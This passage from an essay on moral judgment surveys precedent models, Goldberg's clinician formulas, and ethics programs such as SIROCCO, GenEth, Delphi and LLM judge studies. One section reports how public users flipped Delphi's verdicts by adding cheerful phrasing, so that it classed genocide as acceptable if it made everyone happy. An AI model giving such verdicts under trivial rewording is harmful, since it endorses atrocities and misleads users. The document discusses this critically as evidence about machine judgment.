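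Mullins regards rereading a precedent narrowly as a limited kind of overruling, because it removes a ranking, whereas distinguishing a precedent adds a new ranking to the old ones. He thinks the facts of the old case set the only formal limit on such rereadings, but that there are informal limits too. If many later courts have taken a precedent to be about assistance animals, another court will find it hard to insist that it was about leashes. This seems an accurate account of how judges behave. It also means that the reason model's advantage over the result model depends on people judging whether a rereading is reasonable, and neither model provides a way to do that.

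Horty opposes such rereadings and counts them as overruling. The later court might avoid the issue by treating the missing leash as a factor for the airline and distinguishing the first case, but Mullins replies that the absence of a factor doesn't always favour the other side. For example, not having bribed a rival's employee doesn't help a company accused of stealing a secret, even though bribery would count against it. A court with no information about a leash must also decide whether to assume there wasn't one. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in artificial intelligence and law, examines the same distinction between a missing factor and a negative one in *Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*.

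### Factors that come in degrees

Distress varies in severity. One patient is shaken for an hour, while another can't sleep for a month. It seems natural to let factors have degrees, as HYPO's dimensions did. If the committee once held that a patient's distress wasn't severe enough to justify breaking a promise, then milder distress isn't severe enough in an otherwise identical case.

Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, discusses a surprising result. Adding dimensions to the models makes the reason model and the result model indistinguishable. The committee's cases suggest why. When *p*₂ is a simple factor, the case for keeping the promise is weaker for a patient who has no treatment to choose, but the committee gains no new reason to break it. When *p*₂ is instead the number of days the patient has to choose a treatment, the first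 patient had two days and the new one has sixty. "He has more than two days" is itself a reason to wait, and it wasn't true of the first patient. The committee can therefore use it to distinguish her case from his, and is no longer bound to make the decision that the reason model required.

In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Trevor Bench-Capon and Katie Atkinson think this complication is unnecessary. They use degrees only to organise the facts. Someone first decides whether a patient's distress is severe enough to count as a factor, and precedent then operates on simple factors, as before. Their proposal keeps the difference between the two models, but the committee must still decide how much distress is enough before it can use either one.

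### Whether the facts amount to a factor

To *ascribe* a factor is to decide that it is present in a case. The committee's *d*₁ was that the figures would distress the patient. The doctor sees a man with shaking hands who has made four jokes since he sat down, and she has to decide whether *d*₁ is present. The models take that decision as given, so they leave out much of the work that O'Neill calls appraisal.

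Precedents might help here too. *Precedential Constraint* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2021) distinguishes three kinds. *Framework* precedents divide a type of case into issues. *Preference* precedents settle which factors outweigh others within an issue. *Ascription* precedents limit how people may move from facts to factors. For example, if the committee once found that a patient who wept at the word "scan" would be distressed by the figures, it has some reason to find the same about the next patient who weeps at that word.

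Like a narrower principle, an ascription precedent lets the doctor rely on a decision someone has already made. But her patient hasn't wept, so she has to decide whether the patient's shaking hands and jokes are enough like weeping. She still faces the problem of relevant likeness, though for a smaller question. The committee could make another decision about shaking hands, but someone would have to apply that one too, as in Kant's regress.

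Researchers have since tried to represent more of the steps between facts and outcome. *Hierarchical models of precedential constraint* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) combines dimensions with layers of factors. In the doctor's case, one layer might contain "distressed" and "alone". Both bear on "the figures would harm him", which bears on whether to keep the promise. An earlier decision could then guide the committee on harm even if the promise in that case raised quite different questions. *Defending the Hierarchical Result Models of Precedential Constraint* (Prakken and van Woerkom, 2025) answers criticism from Bench-Capon and allows an intermediate factor like harm to be established more or less strongly.

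These models make it much easier to locate a disagreement. Two members of the committee who reach opposite conclusions may find that they agree on how harm ranks against promises and differ only about whether this man would be harmed. That is real progress over accusing each other of poor judgment. But the members still have to settle the disagreement, and they may fail. *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments* (2024) uses trials with several judges to illustrate that argument can't always resolve a dispute.

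Others hope to skip the stage at which a person lists the factors in each case. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) has language models reason from cases without such a list. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* looks inside language models for signals that correspond to the CATO factors. It judges each signal against the factor's written definition, and these definitions can depend on fine distinctions. One factor is present if someone *could* work out the secret from the product, as a customer might have done with Mason's lemonade, while another is present only if the defendant actually did. A signal that responded to any mention of copying a drink would not distinguish them, and someone would have to read the cases and decide which factor each one contains to discover the error.

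## Formulas and programs fitted to past judgments

A doctor may be good at telling which patients are ready for bad news but be unable to say how she does it. A statistician could try to reproduce her decisions without asking her to explain them. He would record several hundred decisions and some facts about each patient, then look for a formula that predicts the decisions from the facts. If the formula also predicted her decisions about new patients, it would reproduce at least the results of her judgment, though nobody had stated what she knows.

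Psychologists tried this with diagnosis in the 1960s, and the copies turned out slightly better than the originals.

### Clinicians and their formulas

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the work of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. Each had read the results of a personality questionnaire for the same 861 patients and rated how psychotic each patient seemed. The questionnaire produces eleven scores, *x*₁ to *x*₁₁. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula of the form

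predicted rating = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₁₁*x*₁₁

and chose the weights that came closest to that psychologist's own ratings. He didn't use the patients' recorded diagnoses to choose the weights.

Goldberg then compared each psychologist with the formula by measuring how well their ratings correlated with the diagnoses. A correlation is 1 if the ratings match the diagnoses perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The psychologists averaged 0.28 and their formulas 0.31, and 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. The advantage was small, and in two of the seven groups of patients the typical psychologist did better than the formula. But the advantage mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

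A copy can beat the original because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired psychologist may give the same set of scores a different rating from the one she gave it last week, whereas the formula always gives it the same rating. The formula also loses something, because a weighted sum can't represent, for example, a psychologist who worries about one high score only when another is low. Goldberg put the gain and the loss into one equation:

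change in accuracy = *GR*ₑ(1 − *R*ₛ) − *C*√(1 − *R*ₑ²)√(1 − *R*ₛ²)

Here *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, *R*ₑ how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and *G* how closely those two sums agree. *C* measures how much the psychologist gets right that no weighted sum would capture. With the average figures from the study, the gain is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or about 0.072, and the loss is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or about 0.046. The psychologists knew something that their formulas missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than this knowledge improved it.

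Averaging several people's judgments also helps. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, higher than the typical formula's. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula to the average didn't help and made the correlation slightly lower.

Robyn Dawes, an American psychologist, went further in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. He presented evidence that formulas predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does even when nobody has worked out the best weights, and even when every feature has the same weight. This suggests that much of an expert's contribution is knowing which features to look at and whether each counts for or against. O'Neill said that nobody can learn these things from an example. In Goldberg's study, the people who designed the questionnaire had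 already chosen the eleven scores.

### Without a record of who was right

Goldberg meant his method for situations without a reliable record of the right answers, such as a suicide-prevention centre that seldom learns what happened to its callers. But to test it, he had to use patients whose diagnoses were on file.

Ethics has no such file. Suppose a statistician fits a formula to the decisions of one member of the hospital's ethics committee. The formula will average out the difference if she is stricter before lunch than after it, but if she consistently gives too little weight to the wishes of patients who speak poor English, the formula will too. Goldberg quotes a warning by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a formula fitted to judges who share a misconception will copy it. A formula fitted to Thomas Percival's colleagues would have recommended lying to frightened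 patients more reliably than they did.

The formula might still make the committee fairer, since two patients with the same recorded features would get the same answer. That consistency has some value, given that future judges in the Polish study gave the same offender anything from a fine to several years in prison. But it is an improvement only if the recorded features are the ones that matter. Goldberg's psychologists did worse than a formula fitted directly to the diagnoses, a comparison nobody could run for the committee. That formula simply adds three of the questionnaire's scores and subtracts two others, and it reached 0.44, while the best psychologist reached 0.39.

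Even a very accurate formula may not state what the expert knows. Goldberg describes an experiment by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson in which people learned a complicated rule about the size, shape and colour of objects. One person's answers had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct ones, and a weighted sum fitted to his answers reached 0.89. The experimenters had designed the rule so that the effect of each feature depended on the others, so a weighted sum had the wrong form. A student who memorised the weighted sum would have answered more accurately than the person it was fitted to, but would have misunderstood the rule.

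### Principles defined by the cases that cite them

Computer scientists later built programs for ethics, and some of them had the philosophical dispute over principles and examples in mind.

McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, began with much the same difficulty as O'Neill. He thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to define an abstract principle precisely enough to deduce from it what to do. But when experts explain their decisions, they often connect a principle with particular facts. An engineering society's ethics board might cite "hold paramount the safety of the public" and point to an engineer who kept quiet about a cracked beam. Over many decisions, these connections form an *extensional* definition of the principle, or a definition by instances, as one might explain "prime number" by listing 2, 3, 5 and 7.

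McLaren's program, SIROCCO, used a large collection of professional ethics cases in this way. People supplied the cases, in a form the program could compare, along with the experts' links between facts and principles. When someone entered a new case, SIROCCO predicted which principles and earlier cases would be relevant and left the verdict to the user. To test whether the experts' links helped, McLaren compared the full program with a version that lacked them. The full version did better, and it also outperformed a program that searched the text of the cases.

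SIROCCO is good evidence that principles and examples can support each other. The cases give the principle some of its content, and the principle picks out a feature that several cases share. SIROCCO bears more narrowly on O'Neill's argument. A list of primes that ends at 7 doesn't determine whether 9 is prime, just as a list of unsafe beams doesn't determine whether an engineer must report a colleague who drinks. Someone also had to describe each case before SIROCCO could compare it with others, and had already done much of the appraising in describing it.

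A recent successor gives part of that work to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. In *ProEthica*, Rauch and Weber (2026) have a model extract the roles, principles, obligations, events and other elements from a case, and a person then checks them. Their example is a decision by the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers about an engineer who used AI in design work. The model found 134 elements, including 18 principles and 18 obligations, and the reviewer changed a handful of definitions. This is impressive, but the text the model read included the board's own analysis, which names many of the principles, and a doctor listening to a frightened man has no such analysis to read. Rauch's dissertation, *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (2026), also tests the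 system's search for precedents. The search was better than a method that compared passages of text at finding the cases boards had cited, though those citations only record what the boards thought relevant.

### A principle induced from six driving cases

GenEth, a program by the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, reaches verdicts and also produces a principle that nobody gave it. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, they explain that they wanted a way to decide between conflicting duties like Ross's, and that they got the idea from Rawls's reflective equilibrium.

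Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate the program with a car that can take control from its driver. An ethicist enters a case by naming the features that matter, scoring how far each of the two possible acts satisfies or violates the matching duty, and saying which act is better. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. In another, he weaves in and out of his lane for no apparent reason. The ethicist scores them like this:

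| | Preventing collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an object: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Avoiding an object: leave him alone (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Weaving: take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Weaving: leave him alone | 1 | −1 | 1 |

GenEth subtracts the worse act's scores from the better act's, which gives (0, 0, 2) for the first case and (0, 2, −2) for the second. It starts with a principle so general that it ranks every act above every other, then raises the minimum score required for each duty until the principle no longer favours any act that the ethicist rejected. If that also excludes an act the ethicist preferred, the program adds an alternative condition to cover it. After these two cases, the principle is that one act is better than another if

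- it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, or
- it is no more than 1 point worse on staying in lane and no more than 1 point worse on autonomy.

Nobody had to state this beforehand. GenEth also flags a contradiction when an ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. She must then add a feature that distinguishes the cases, widen the scale or change one of her verdicts. This check applies the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, and she can't skip it when she is tired.

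The principle can still go badly wrong. The version the Andersons give after six cases ranks one act above another if it is at least 1 point better on staying in lane, whatever else is true of it. It does the same if the act is at least 1 point better on preventing imminent harm. Suppose a pedestrian steps out, the driver carries straight on, and only a swerve into the empty next lane will save her. Taking control is better on preventing harm, and leaving the driver alone is better on staying in lane, so the principle ranks each act above the other. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and that more would refine the principle. An ethicist could add the pedestrian case and GenEth would adjust, but the ethicist would first have to think of the case or find out about it some other way.

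The Andersons tested GenEth with 28 questions on four subjects, including driving and reminding patients to take medicine. Five ethicists answered them, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so its answers to those were bound to match the judgments of the ethicist who supplied them. One of the five worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without her answers, the figure is 95 out of 112 (85%). There was no question on which a majority of the ethicists disagreed with the program. The most disputed subject was whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment or accept his decision, which is the closest of the four to what doctors have to judge at a bedside.

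Because of such disagreements, the Andersons hold that machines shouldn't decide matters on which ethicists differ. That is sensible, but it limits their method to cases where people already agree about both the verdicts and the features behind them.

### Guarini's networks

GenEth produces a principle that people can read. Marcello Guarini wanted to know whether a system could work without one. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he trained small neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units, to classify cases of killing and allowing to die. He supplied short coded descriptions of who did what, with what motive and what consequence, and labelled each acceptable or unacceptable. Training adjusted the strength of the connections until the outputs matched the labels. The network then classified cases that weren't in its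 training data.

Particularists can take some encouragement from the network's ability to generalise without a list of principles. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that it generalised because there was a pattern to find, which is what they claimed about people. Both sides are partly right, because the connection strengths are a finite description of a pattern, but no student could learn ethics by reading them.

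The networks are too small to settle the dispute. Guarini's coding allowed for only a few motives and consequences, so a new case could not contain anything unexpected. Particularists think that new cases can always raise unexpected considerations. Guarini also noticed that people not only classify cases but also reconsider a verdict when someone shows them a similar case that they judged differently. He doubted that anyone could explain this without giving principles some role.

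### Delphi

With a language model, people can describe a case in ordinary words instead of listing its features or scoring duties, as all these systems required. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues used one to build Delphi, which they trained on about 1.7 million examples of moral judgments by people in the United States. A user could type in any act and get back a short verdict.

Delphi often responded well to details. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In the first version of the paper, human raters accepted about 92% of its answers, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a more general model without this training.

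When the public tried Delphi, users found that adding a cheerful phrase could reverse a verdict, and that the system classified genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. The training examples presumably included many harmless acts that made people happy and very few cases of genocide. In the journal version, published in 2025 as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system for predicting the judgments of US participants. They report that it generalises better than untrained models but has limited cultural awareness and picks up common biases. They also try combining it with explicit moral constraints, which is closer to what O'Neill would recommend than to Winch's advice to look only at examples.

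Later models rarely make Delphi's cruder mistakes, so its failures are poor evidence about what current systems can do. Its success rate is also weak evidence that it judged well, because the raters checked whether its answers agreed with what they and people like them thought.

### Models and judges in the same case

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, to repeat an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided an imaginary war-crimes appeal. The original researchers had varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy had influenced the judges and precedent had little effect, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent closely and sympathy didn't affect its decisions. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions but couldn't make it decide more like the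 judges.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), tested the newer GPT-5 on a different experiment, about which state's law should govern a claim for damages. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

The second experiment had a legally correct answer to compare decisions with, rather like Goldberg's file of diagnoses. But the answer was correct according to the text of the law, and Hart and Fuller disagreed about whether good judges should always follow the text. Some of the judges who departed from it may simply have liked the claimant, while others may have been correcting the law as Aristotle's fair-minded person would. We can't tell from the figures which judges did which, so they don't establish that the model is the better judge. They do show that a model can follow a precedent or a rule consistently without becoming any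 easier to persuade that a particular case is an exception. A patient might well prefer a doctor who decides like one of the judges to one who decides like the model.

### Models that are given principles

AI companies also write principles for their models and use them in training and testing. Two studies from 2025 examined how far those principles determine what a model should do, and their results come close to an experimental test of O'Neill's claims about principles.

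In *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two worthwhile aims, such as being helpful to a business and being fair to its customers. They gave these to twelve leading models from four companies. In more than 70,000 cases, the models differed substantially in which aim they favoured. The researchers then checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published principles. Frequent violations were five to thirteen times as common in cases where the models disagreed strongly. Three other models judged whether the responses complied with the principles, and they agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

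The cases were chosen to be hard, so these numbers don't describe ordinary use, and more recent models may agree more often. But the last result holds even if every model behaved well. All three were given the same principles and the same response, and they often disagreed about whether the response complied because it was unclear how the principles applied.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lucy He and colleagues, approaches the same problem as a legal one. The researchers measured how consistently a panel of models applied written rules to 5,000 scenarios from real conversations with chatbots. They tried rewriting the rules that caused disagreement, as a legislature might, and giving the models instructions for interpreting them, like the conventions courts use to read statutes. Both methods made the panel more consistent.

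Rewriting a rule so that its readers agree on how to apply it is close to what Richardson called specification. The hospital's rule "correct a patient's false beliefs within two minutes" would also have produced agreement, but readers can agree on how to apply a rule that fails to serve its purpose. Any panel would agree almost perfectly on how to apply "Never mention survival figures," for example. Somebody still has to compare the rewritten rule with the purpose of the old one.

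### The argument from uncodifiability

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that machines can't make moral judgments at all. They were writing about weapons that choose their own targets. Their argument relies on McDowell's thesis, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can codify what a person with good moral judgment knows.
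2. A machine can act only on rules that someone has codified.
3. So a machine can't have good moral judgment.

The argument fits a program like GenEth, which decides by a principle anyone can read, but it fits language models and Guarini's networks badly. These systems run on exact instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, and none of those instructions is a moral principle that a person could learn and apply. A trained system can therefore compute verdicts without anyone having codified the knowledge behind them. If "rules" means moral principles, the second premise is false, and if it means instructions for arithmetic, the first premise doesn't apply, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

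Uncodifiability is not evidence that no computation could match a wise person's verdicts, as the example of chess shows. A defender could still fall back on that claim, and it might be true.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument, which this reply does not answer. They hold that even a machine whose verdicts were always correct would not act for the right reasons, because it would not respond to moral reasons as a person does. Whether that is true of current models depends on what it takes to respond to a reason, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

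### Whether matching verdicts is judging

We can learn more about a program by changing a detail of a case and seeing whether its verdict changes than by looking at its overall score. A student who has stolen the answers to an exam can match the examiner perfectly without knowing anything, but changing a question will usually expose him. If changing "save your child" to "please your child" reverses a program's verdict, the program is at least sensitive to something relevant. If adding "and everyone is happy" reverses its verdict about genocide, it is sensitive to the wrong thing.

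Programs can pass many such tests, and it would be unreasonable to insist that they only match answers no matter how they respond to new cases. But most of the tests cover only part of what people mean by judgment. Someone has already written the case out in a paragraph, left out the irrelevant details, and asked whether the act is wrong. The doctor whose patient hands her a travel-insurance form has to notice that there is a moral question and then work out what to say to him, which is different from classifying what someone else has written. Language models can also produce words, and may do it well, but a score for correct verdicts is little evidence of how well they do it.

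### The lesson in the training cases

Examples are just as open to different readings when a program trains on a million of them. The doctor could take different lessons from her colleague's conversations because some features always went together. Designers of learning programs face the same difficulty, and they deal with it by choosing in advance what sort of lesson the program should draw. Goldberg's formulas could only add up weighted scores. GenEth looks for the most general principle that fits. Anderson and Anderson mention that another standard method, the decision tree, produced a different rule from the same driving cases, one that covered fewer new situations. They preferred GenEth's rule, but since both methods used the same cases, the cases can't have been the basis for that preference.

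Language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing before anyone gives them a moral verdict, so they have something like the background that lets the doctor ignore her colleague's rolled-up sleeves. This probably explains why they make fewer silly mistakes than a small network would, but it doesn't settle the hard cases. The twelve models that Zhang and colleagues tested had learned from much of the same writing, but their answers still favoured different aims in tens of thousands of cases.

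A hospital that trained a model on its best doctors' conversations would therefore need to find out which pattern the model had learned. It could test the model on a rushed visit, but someone there would think to do that only if they already suspected that having time mattered more than sitting down.
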